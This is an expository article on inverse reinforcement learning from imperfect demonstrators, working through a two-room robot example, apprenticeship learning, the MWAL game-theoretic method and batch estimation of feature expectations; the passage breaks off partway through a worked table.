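# Learning a single reward function from sub-optimal demonstrations

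## What it means to infer a reward from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent is after, from a record of what the agent did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse methods are useful when the reward is hard to write down. Driving is the usual example, because a driver can show how to trade speed against comfort and safety far more easily than put numbers on the trade. This difficulty motivated Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also mention the study of animal behaviour.

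Most of these methods assume that the demonstrator, the agent whose behaviour is recorded, behaves optimally, but real demonstrators seldom do. Fewer methods drop or weaken this assumption and still learn a single reward. An agent trained on the right reward can avoid mistakes that it would repeat if it simply copied the demonstrator.

### A robot with two rooms

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose there are two rooms, a workshop and a dock with a charger. A robot starts in the workshop, and at each step it can stay where it is or move to the other room. It gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in the dock and 0 for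 each step that begins in the workshop, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The best policy here is to move to the dock at once and stay there, and its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. We call the robot that follows this policy the expert, the usual word for a demonstrator assumed to be optimal. A second robot, the ditherer, tosses a fair coin at each step in the workshop to decide whether to move, and stays in the dock once it arrives. Its expected return is 8.18. A policy's sub-optimality gap is the expected return of the best policy minus its own, under the given reward, so the ditherer's gap is 0.82.

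Two further quantities appear in almost every method. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The occupancy measure is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with a visit at step t again weighted by γ^t.

| State and action | Reward | Q, following the expert afterwards | Expert's occupancy | Ditherer's occupancy |
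|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Workshop, move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8.18 |
| Dock, move | 1 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each occupancy by the reward in its row and adding up gives the policy's expected return. This is why the occupancy measure is so useful. It separates the behaviour, which the observer can see, from the reward, which the observer wants, and the return is linear in the reward. (The occupancies here sum to 10, or 1/(1 − γ). Some authors multiply them by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1.)

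Nobody can list a reward for each state when there are millions of states, so Abbeel and Ng took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Two features are enough for the robot, namely whether it is in the dock and whether it is moving. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted sums of those features, which are 9 and 1 for the expert and 8.18 and 0.91 for the ditherer. If the weights are 1 for the dock and 0 for moving, the returns are 9 and 8.18, as above. If the weight for moving is -0.5 instead, they drop to 8.5 and 7.73. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights, so an observer who only wants to perform as well as the expert can match the expert's feature expectations without learning the weights.

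### The inverse problem and its many solutions

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) stated the problem in the form that later work inherited: given observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, extract the reward function. The paper's central theorem, in the version that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, covers rewards that depend only on the state. Let P_π be the matrix of next-state probabilities under the observed policy π, P_a the same matrix when the agent takes action a everywhere, and I the identity matrix. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

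(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state under π. The inequality means that no alternative action can lead, on average, to a next state with a higher expected return than the observed action does.

To apply the theorem to the two rooms, let each step in the workshop give a reward of x and each step in the dock a reward of y. Under the expert's policy, the dock is worth 10y and the workshop x + 9y, so the theorem's condition reduces to y ≥ x in both rooms. The expert's policy is optimal for every pair of values that satisfies this condition. These pairs include the true reward, but also rewards that make the workshop far worse than the dock and others that make it only slightly worse. More footage of the same expert in the same two rooms would not narrow the choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing in 1998 that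 even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

A reward of zero everywhere also fits the behaviour, as does any constant reward, because it makes every policy optimal. Rescaling a reward or adding the same amount in every state doesn't change the fit either. As Amin and Singh put it, an agent should not care whether its reward comes in dollars or cents. They regard these two sources of ambiguity as partly a matter of notation and focus on a third, where two rewards differ in substance but behaviour in one environment is not enough to distinguish them. In their example, an agent in a grid maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarded, or perhaps another square y carries a small reward too, and the agent passes through it when a shortest path allows. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4,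 the agent heads for y, which indicates that y is rewarded too.

Shaping is less obvious than rescaling and causes more trouble. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the formula. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace R by

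R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs, apart from −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay as they were.

The new reward can look nothing like the old one. Suppose Φ is 10 in the dock and 0 in the workshop. The shaped reward is then 9 for moving into the dock, 0 for staying there, and −9 for leaving. A person reading it would conclude that the robot's goal is to arrive at the dock, although the original reward function rewards being there.

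The confusion is harmless as long as nothing in the building changes. But suppose the observer has stored the shaped reward as one number per state and action, and the door into the dock starts to jam, opening on one attempt in ten, while the way out still works. A robot in the dock should stay there under the original reward, but under the stored reward it should leave, losing 9, and then gain 9 each time it pushes at the jammed door. Skalse and Abate prove more generally, for the standard models of behaviour, that the ambiguity is harmless if the learnt reward is used in the environment where the observer learnt it, but that nobody can guarantee the reward will transfer to a new one.

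Any method that returns one reward therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem inherently ill-posed. It lists margin rules like theirs alongside maximum-entropy methods, which choose the reward that adds the fewest assumptions while remaining consistent with the data. The alternative is to keep all the candidates, which together are called the feasible reward set.

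### When the demonstrator is wrong

All of this assumes a perfect expert. Suppose instead that the recorded robot has the same two actions but is programmed never to try the door, so it stays in the workshop forever. An observer who treats this behaviour as optimal runs the same calculation and gets x ≥ y. This excludes the true reward, which is 0 for the workshop and 1 for the dock, and the only remaining candidates that also fit the expert's behaviour are the constant rewards. A robot trained on a typical reward satisfying x ≥ y, say 1 for the workshop and 0 for the dock, will repeat the mistake by staying in the workshop, and will earn a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 9.

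Treating the ditherer as optimal leads to a different error. A policy that mixes two actions can be optimal only if both are equally good, which forces x = y. The observer therefore concludes that the demonstrator has no preference between the rooms, even though it earns 91 per cent of the best possible return.

In both cases, the behavioural model, the assumed link between a demonstrator's reward and what the demonstrator does, has failed. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far a demonstrator can depart from such a model before the learnt reward stops having the right optimal policies. The model that assumes optimality tolerates no departure. Boltzmann rationality is a softer model in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is taken under optimal play and β sets how reliable the demonstrator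 is. Under this model, the learnt reward still has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability.

That condition allows for occasional mistakes but not habitual ones. Suppose a demonstrator prefers the wrong room, staying in the workshop four times in five and leaving the dock four times in five. A Boltzmann observer with β set to 1 can explain these four-to-one odds only if the workshop's reward is about 1.54 higher per step than the dock's. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that methods that maximise the likelihood of the data tend to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, whether or not it is any good.

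Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, inferred rewards from simulated demonstrators, used them to plan, and measured how much of the attainable reward each plan collected. The plans did poorly when the inference assumed an optimal demonstrator but the demonstrator had any noise, or when it assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator but there was no noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, describe a short-sighted agent in a grid that walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann model can explain this choice only if the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. In their tests, using the wrong model of the demonstrator harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

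Hong and colleagues (2022) give a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Under assumptions they consider mild, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, so better models give better rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this result measures error as the plain distance between two reward functions, and rewards can be close in that sense but opposite in effect. For example, a reward of 0.01 in the dock and 0 in the workshop is very close to the reverse. The proof also requires a single best-fitting reward, and the zero reward and shaping usually rule that out. The objection seems right for unrestricted rewards, but the result is more useful where a short list of features has already removed most of the ambiguity.

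### Four kinds of imperfection

"Sub-optimal" covers several situations that leave an observer with different things to work with.

The ditherer has a fixed but mediocre policy. Kim and colleagues attribute such data to limited skill, scarce resources or corrupted records. More data from the ditherer would only make the estimate of that policy more precise. The missing information has to come from outside the behaviour. For instance, an engineer may know that charging is never a cost, which rules out every reward with y below x.

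A demonstrator may also be improving during the recording. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) calls such a demonstrator the learner and the party inferring the reward the observer. The observer assumes only that each policy is better than the one before, not that any of them is good. Suppose the robot spends Monday in the workshop, dithers on Tuesday and goes straight to the dock on Wednesday. The returns on those days are 10x, 1.82x + 8.18y and x + 9y, which rise only if y is greater than x. The learner's improvement therefore rules out the zero reward, which is consistent with any expert's behaviour. The learner's mistakes are also evidence, because correcting them shows what to avoid, which an expert may never do.

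In practice, perhaps the most common case is a group of demonstrators with unequal skill. *Sub-optimal Experts Mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) gives the example of a racing team with professionals, test drivers and juniors. Kim and colleagues point to the human raters who supply training data for language models. Pooling everyone's data and assuming a common standard repeats the workshop error in a milder form, with the most weight on whoever produced the most data. The differences between demonstrators are informative only if the observer knows, or can estimate, who is better.

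The last kind of imperfection is in the record, and it can occur even when the expert is flawless. Batch data are a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state), with no further access to the environment. Most methods propose a reward, find a policy that does well on it, and compare that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's. Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011), in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, note that this normally requires complete trajectories from the expert and a simulator to run each proposed policy. With only a batch, the observer has to estimate what one policy would achieve from data that another policy produced. This is called off-policy estimation, and Geist and Scherrer (2014) survey its sizeable literature in *Off-policy Learning with Eligibility Traces*. In the two-room example, the ditherer's log contains both of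 the workshop actions and many steps of staying in the dock, which is enough to work out that going straight to the dock earns 9. But the robot never leaves the dock in the log, so the log can't be used to evaluate any policy that does.

### What decides the procedure

Each method in this field replaces the assumption of optimality with some other information. Which method applies depends on what information the observer has.

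If the environment can be simulated, the observer can run any candidate policy, measure its feature expectations directly, and look for policies that do better than the demonstrator. Otherwise, the observer must rely on the batch and is limited by how much of the environment the batch covers.

A learning history constrains the reward through the direction in which behaviour changes, but only if the log keeps the order and the learner really was improving. If the three days of the robot's week were shuffled, we could no longer make this inference.

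What can be inferred about the reward depends on what is known about the demonstrators' quality. Ranking the expert above the ditherer establishes that y exceeds x, but not by how much. Knowing only that the ditherer falls short of the best policy by at most 0.9 limits the difference without settling its sign, since y can exceed x by at most 1.1 but x could still exceed y by up to 0.11. Poiani and colleagues assume both an optimal expert and bounds of this kind, which together settle the sign and limit the size. Often nobody has recorded a ranking or a bound. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) starts from such data and treats each demonstrator as an unknown mixture of one optimal and one sub-optimal pattern of behaviour, so the skill levels have to be estimated from the same demonstrations as everything else.

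## Matching or beating a mediocre demonstrator when the environment can be simulated

With a simulator, an algorithm can learn from a demonstrator by searching through policies. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng search for a policy that matches the demonstrator. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) search for one that does at least as well as the demonstrator, and sometimes better, under every reward the engineer considers possible. But their method requires the engineer to know whether each feature is good or bad.

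### The apprenticeship loop

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ for those of the apprentice, the agent in training. If μ is within a distance ε of μ_E, and the reward weights w have length at most 1, the two returns w·μ and w·μ_E differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng therefore look for a policy that comes this close:

1. Average the discounted feature counts over the recorded trajectories to estimate μ_E.
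2. Pick any policy and measure its feature expectations in the simulator.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Stop if the margin is ε or less.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 3.

Step 3, the inverse reinforcement learning step, guesses a reward that would explain why the demonstrator behaved as it did and not like any of the candidates. This requires solving a quadratic program, the same one that trains a support vector machine. A simpler version, the projection method, keeps a point that starts at the first policy's feature expectations, and uses the vector from that point to μ_E as the reward weights. After each new policy, the point moves as close as possible to μ_E along the line joining it to the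 new policy's feature expectations.

With k features, both versions stop after at most a constant times k/((1−γ)ε)² · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds and return a list of policies. The designer can inspect the list and pick one policy, or draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average as close as possible to μ_E.

In the two-room example, the ditherer's feature expectations are 8.18 for being in the dock and 0.91 for moving. Suppose the first candidate policy stays in the workshop forever and scores 0 on both. The projection method then sets the weights to 8.18 and 0.91, and the best policy for these weights goes straight to the dock and stays there, scoring 9 and 1. The ditherer's scores are exactly ten elevenths of these, so the loop stops with a mixture that goes straight to the dock in ten runs out of eleven and never leaves the workshop in the other. The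 loop had found the best policy, but mixing it with the worst one lowers the return to the ditherer's 8.18.

Syed and Schapire complain more generally that the guarantee is two-sided, so the apprentice does almost as well as the demonstrator but also almost as badly. This complaint applies to the mixture. A designer who inspected the list of policies could take the better one, but would have to know which one that was, and the loop has no way to use that knowledge.

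In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the learnt policies copied the demonstrator's style, including bad driving. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the loop ran for 30 rounds on each recording. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The driver scored 0.117 on the collision feature and the learnt policy scored 0.133, with a weight of +0.234 on collisions. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, scoring 0.060 on collisions, while the learnt policy scored 0.054. The weight on collisions was +0.009, which would suggest that the driver slightly preferred to crash, although the driver was indifferent to collisions.

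Abbeel and Ng do not claim that such weights are right. Their guarantee holds even if the recovered reward differs from the true one, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also notes. New work still builds on the loop, including *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025).

### Apprenticeship as a game

Syed and Schapire keep the weighted sum of features but require the weights to be zero or positive and to add up to 1. Making them add up to 1 only fixes the scale, but ruling out negative weights assumes that more of any feature is never worse, other things being equal. The engineer therefore replaces a harmful feature, such as collisions, with its absence.

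The apprentice chooses a mixed policy ψ, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the weights that make ψ look worst in comparison with the demonstrator. The apprentice wants the policy whose worst case is best:

v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

This is a zero-sum game with value v\*. The best mixed policy earns at least v\* more than the demonstrator, as long as the true weights satisfy the restriction.

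This is useful because v\* cannot be negative. Syed and Schapire prove that with von Neumann's minimax theorem, which allows the two players to move in the opposite order without changing the value. If the adversary fixes the weights first, the apprentice faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and can play an optimal policy, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives a shorter argument: the apprentice could always play the demonstrator's own policy, which guarantees a difference of zero.

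Reversing the order of play also gives v\* a second meaning. If the adversary chooses the weights first, the apprentice can gain at most the demonstrator's sub-optimality gap under those weights. The adversary chooses weights that minimize this gain, so v\* is the demonstrator's smallest gap under any permitted reward. It is positive only if the demonstrator is sub-optimal under every permitted reward.

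That condition is demanding. If being in the dock is the only feature, the ditherer's gap and the value of the game are both 0.82. If a second feature penalises moving, with a weight of 0.1 on the dock and 0.9 on the penalty, then going straight to the dock, staying in the workshop and dithering between the two all earn zero overall. The ditherer is therefore optimal for a permitted reward, and the value of the game drops to zero.

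### A game with two policies

Suppose the apprentice has two policies to choose from, besides copying the demonstrator.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Policy B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Demonstrator | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A with probability 5/12, otherwise B | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Either policy alone can do worse than the demonstrator: A scores 0.2 below it if only feature 2 matters, and B scores 0.1 below it if only feature 1 matters. If the apprentice plays A with probability p, its lead over the demonstrator is 0.6p − 0.1 on feature 1 and 0.4 − 0.6p on feature 2. The adversary will put all the weight on the feature with the smaller lead, so the apprentice does best by making the leads equal, with p = 5/12. Its lead is then 0.15 on both features, and therefore under every permitted weighting.

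The adversary's best weights make A and B equally good, so the apprentice gains nothing by favouring either. A earns 0.9w₁ + 0.2w₂ and B earns 0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂, which are equal when w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Both policies then earn 0.55 and the demonstrator earns 0.4, so the difference is again 0.15.

The calculation of the weights (0.5, 0.5) does not use the demonstrator's scores, so it gives no reason to read them as the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. Suppose the demonstrator instead scored 0.5 on feature 1 and 0.3 on feature 2, perhaps because it cared more about feature 1. The apprentice should now play A with probability 7/12, but the least favourable weights would still be (0.5, 0.5).

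Of all the available weights, these put the demonstrator closest to optimal, with a gap of 0.15, compared with 0.5 if only feature 1 counts and 0.4 if only feature 2 does. Someone might adopt them on the assumption that the demonstrator was as close to optimal as the features allow, but the game doesn't require that assumption.

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, prove the general version. If the demonstrator is optimal for the true reward, the adversary's best weights are exactly the permitted weights for which the demonstrator is optimal, including the true weights. If the demonstrator is sub-optimal, they prove only that the apprentice's policy is optimal for the adversary's best weights. This matches the example, where no permitted weights make the demonstrator optimal.

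The guarantee applies to the mixed policy and is lost when someone retrains from the learned weights. Suppose the true weights are (0.9, 0.1), and an engineer trains a new agent on the learned weights (0.5, 0.5). The agent may well settle on policy B, which is as good as A under that reward. B's true return is 0.35, less than the demonstrator's 0.4, whereas the mixture's is 0.55.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

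Two policies are easy to balance by hand, but a real environment has an enormous number of them. Syed and Schapire therefore adapt a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. Their algorithm, MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning), needs an estimate of μ_E and a number of rounds T. It gives each feature i a tally W_i, which starts at 1, and repeats these steps T times:

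1. Divide the tallies by their sum to get the weights w.
2. Find the best policy for the reward with weights w, by any standard method.
3. Measure its feature expectations μ in the simulator.
4. Multiply each W_i by β raised to the power G_i, where G_i = ((1−γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4 and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

G_i measures how far the apprentice exceeds the demonstrator on feature i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because β is less than 1, features on which the latest policy has a large lead lose weight relative to the others, so the next policy is optimized with more emphasis on the features where the latest one did less well. The algorithm returns a mixture that plays each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

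In the example, the weights start at (0.5, 0.5) and A and B tie. Suppose the first round picks A. Its lead is 0.5 on feature 1 and −0.2 on feature 2, so weight shifts to feature 2 and the second round picks B. The first twelve rounds go A, B, B, A, B, A, B, B, A, B, A, B. These five plays of A and seven of B are exactly the best mixture, and the leads on each feature add up to 1.8, or 0.15 per round. After the twelfth round, the weights are back at (0.5, 0.5).

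Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture earns at least V(π_E) + v\* − ε, where V(π_E) is the demonstrator's return. If the policies and feature expectations in each round are exact, the features express the true reward exactly, and the trajectories are long enough for truncation not to matter, it is enough to have

T ≥ 81 ln k / (2ε²(1−γ)²) rounds and m ≥ 18 ln(2k/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)²) recorded trajectories.

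Errors in any of these use up part of ε. With three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is about 4,450 rounds, in a setting where no return can exceed 10. With 3,000 features it is only about 32,400, because it grows with the logarithm of k, the number of features. The bound for Abbeel and Ng's loop grows with k ln k.

The number of demonstrations required by the formula looks worse, at about 8,600 trajectories for three features and 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far less data can be enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng estimated each driving style from one trajectory of 1,200 samples.

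The guarantee applies to the average over runs. In the example, the apprentice plays A throughout in five runs out of twelve, and if only feature 2 matters, it does worse than the demonstrator in all of those runs. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee by itself, but identifying such a policy would require knowing the true weights.

### When a feature points the wrong way

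Everything so far depends on the engineer correctly identifying each feature as beneficial or harmful. Suppose feature 2 is harmful, but the engineer enters it as a benefit. The mixture has 0.15 more of it than the demonstrator, so its true advantage is 0.15 times the weight on feature 1 minus 0.15 times the size of the penalty on feature 2. If the true weights are 0.2 and −0.8, the demonstrator earns −0.24 and the mixture −0.33. The calculated value of the game is still 0.15, and nothing in the procedure would alert the engineer to the mistake.

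Correcting the direction changes the scores on feature 2 to −0.2 for A, −0.8 for B and −0.4 for the demonstrator. A now beats the demonstrator on both features, by 0.5 and 0.2, so the apprentice always plays A and is sure to gain at least 0.2. The adversary puts all its weight on feature 2 because the apprentice's lead is smallest there.

An engineer who doesn't know whether a higher score on feature 2 is better or worse can include both the feature and its negative, as Syed and Schapire recommend. Any difference from the demonstrator's score on feature 2 then counts as a loss under one of the two, so the best possible value is zero. Playing A two thirds of the time and B otherwise achieves this value. It scores 0.7 on feature 1 and 0.4 on feature 2, which beats the demonstrator on feature 1. But copying the demonstrator also achieves zero, so the two policies tie under the max-min objective.

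Including the negative of every feature as an extra feature makes the value zero in every problem, and the apprentice then only imitates the demonstrator. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, derive the same result in another way. If each weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the apprentice's worst-case loss equals the sum of the absolute differences between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's, so minimising that loss is feature matching. The guaranteed improvement over Abbeel and Ng therefore comes entirely from knowing the sign of each feature's weight, and a wrong sign can make the apprentice do worse instead of better.

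### Learning to drive from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a driving simulator with a three-lane highway and random traffic. The three features were collision (0 during contact with another car, 1/2 otherwise), off-road (0 on the grass, 1/2 otherwise) and speed (1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds). One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

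| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both drivers' faults to the last digit. MWAL did better both times, but for different reasons.

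For the last row, μ_E was set to zero, so the apprentice had no demonstrations and looked for the best policy under the worst permitted weights. The figures were the same as when it learned from the bad driver. That driver seems to have taught the apprentice nothing, and the good driving came from the engineer specifying that speed is good and that collisions and driving on grass are bad.

The demonstrations did matter with the fast driver. The apprentice kept the top speed and had 0.5 collisions per second, whereas without a demonstrator it would have slowed down to avoid all collisions. No policy can beat this driver on speed, so the adversary can hold the value of the game to zero by putting all the weight on speed. The theorem therefore guaranteed no improvement over the driver, yet the collision rate fell by more than half.

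### Linear programs and convex versions

Syed and colleagues later solved the game with a single linear program. Its variables are the entries x(s, a) of an occupancy measure and a number B, the apprentice's smallest lead over the demonstrator on any feature. The program maximises B subject to two sets of linear constraints. The first set requires the apprentice's score on each feature to exceed the demonstrator's by at least B. The second ensures that some policy could produce x by requiring the visits to each state to equal its starting probability plus γ times the flow of visits from earlier states. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a there.

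The result is an ordinary policy that needs no random draw at the start of each run. MWAL's mixture can also be turned into an ordinary policy with the same expected return, by averaging the occupancy measures of its policies and dividing in the same way.

In a 48-by-48 grid world with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds to reach 95 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's return, while three versions of MWAL took between 1,128 and 2,321 seconds. Syed and colleagues then tried three drivers who were each optimal for one feature but mediocre on the others, and scored the apprentices under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights.

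| Demonstrator's strength | Demonstrator | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

(Average returns this high are possible only if the random weights did not have to add up to 1, but that doesn't affect the ranking.)

Both methods have the same theoretical guarantee, which here ensures only that the learned policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, because each driver is optimal for a permitted reward and the value of the game is therefore zero. Many policies reach that value, as the two-thirds mixture and the plain copy did in the example above. Syed and colleagues suggest that the linear program does not break such ties well. They recommend MWAL to anyone who suspects that the demonstrator is far from optimal, although they have no theorem that explains its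 advantage.

These linear programs become unmanageable when there are too many states to list. *Efficient Performance Bounds* approximates the occupancy measure and the value function with a small number of features and improves these approximations by sampling transitions from a simulator. The number of samples required doesn't depend on the number of states, but Kamoutsi and colleagues add an error term for whatever the approximation cannot represent.

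A more recent approach does try to return a meaningful reward. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and start from the engineer's guess ĉ at the true cost of each state and action. They choose the cost c that minimises

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the demonstrator's sub-optimality gap under c).

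A large α keeps the answer close to the guess, while a small α shifts it towards costs under which the demonstrator does well. When α = 0, this is the adversary's problem from the game, but over a wider class of costs.

The test problem was a shop that can hold 15 units of a product and faces random demand averaging 10. The true order cost was 3, the holding cost 0.5 and the selling price 15. The demonstrator behaved as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and so kept too little stock. The engineer guessed 4, 2 and 14 for the three parameters. With α = 0.1, the method returned 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, and the apprentice's policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units.

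The policy is impressive given the demonstrator, but the recovered costs are less so because they remain close to the guess. The order cost moved towards the truth, the price hardly moved, and the holding cost moved away from the truth and towards the demonstrator's mistaken view. In a separate test with an optimal demonstrator, the error in the recovered costs grew as Junca and Leiva made the guess worse. They leave open how to choose α, which sets how far to trust the demonstrator.

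## Learning a reward from a fixed batch of recorded data

The projection method and MWAL both run every new policy in a simulator. Hospitals rarely have a simulator they trust and would not try an untested policy on patients, but they do have plenty of records. *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* introduced LSTD-μ, an estimator that lets the apprenticeship loop run on recorded transitions alone. It works when the records cover what the candidate policies do, but can fail badly otherwise. Most later work on the problem deals with that failure.

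### Which steps need a simulator

The loop needs a simulator only to find the best policy for the current weights and to measure that policy's feature expectations. The other steps are arithmetic on numbers the observer already has.

Klein's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013), develops the method further. It describes the usual way to measure a policy, which is to run it in a simulator from a chosen state for a fixed number of steps, add up the discounted features, and average the totals over many runs. The real system could replace the simulator, but someone would have to put it into arbitrary states and let a possibly terrible policy control it without breaking anything. Building a simulator is also hard. Klein's example is the helicopter aerobatics work of Abbeel, Coates and Ng, where most of the contribution was learning a model of the helicopter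 and inverse reinforcement learning played only a small part. Averaging over more runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct errors caused by an inaccurate simulator.

### Estimating feature expectations from a log

Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of features when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the candidate policy π afterwards. Separating the first step from the rest gives

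μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ(s′, π(s′))],

where φ(s, a) is the list of feature values and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation for the action-value function Q, with the features in the place of the reward. Taken one at a time, each feature expectation is the value that π would have if that feature were the whole reward. Any method that estimates values from a log can therefore estimate feature expectations as well.

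LSTD-μ adapts least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), which Bradtke and Barto published in 1996 and Lagoudakis and Parr extended to action values in 2003. It approximates each feature expectation as a weighted sum zᵀψ(s, a) of p chosen basis functions ψ, and has to find the p coefficients in z. For feature j, every recorded transition (s, a, s′) supplies a target, φ_j(s, a) + γzᵀψ(s′, π(s′)). Least squares then looks for the coefficients ω that minimise

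Σ [φ_j(s, a) + γzᵀψ(s′, π(s′)) − ωᵀψ(s, a)]²,

with the sum running over the log. The target itself depends on z, so the method asks for a z that reproduces itself, meaning that the best ω is z again. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero and then putting ω = z gives a linear system Az = b_j, where

A = Σ ψ(s, a)[ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ and b_j = Σ ψ(s, a)φ_j(s, a).

Feature j appears in b_j but not in A, so the algorithm inverts A only once for all k features. Klein notes that the amount of computation grows at the same rate as for a single value function. In practice, the algorithm inverts A + λI, where λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable.

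The algorithm keeps the recorded state s, action a and next state s′, and uses the candidate policy only to replace the demonstrator's action in s′ with π(s′). This is valid because the next state depends on s and a, regardless of which policy chose a. The recorded transitions can be in any order, and the policy that produced them can be unknown.

Working with action values makes this possible. Geist and Scherrer treat the harder case of estimating values for states alone, where each transition must be reweighted by the ratio π(a|s)/π₀(a|s). Here π₀ is the policy that produced the log, and the observer must know it. If π always takes the same action in a state, transitions that record a different action there get a weight of zero.

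### Four transitions in two rooms

The workshop is state 1 and the dock is state 2. A single feature equals 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. The candidate policy moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. In this example, the log holds one transition for each state-action pair, perhaps from a robot that chose its actions by tossing a coin. With one basis function for each pair, the coefficients are the four unknown values.

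| Recorded transition | Candidate's next action | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, stay), ends in 1 | move | μ(1, stay) = 0 + 0.9 μ(1, move) | 8.1 |
| (1, move), ends in 2 | stay | μ(1, move) = 0 + 0.9 μ(2, stay) | 9 |
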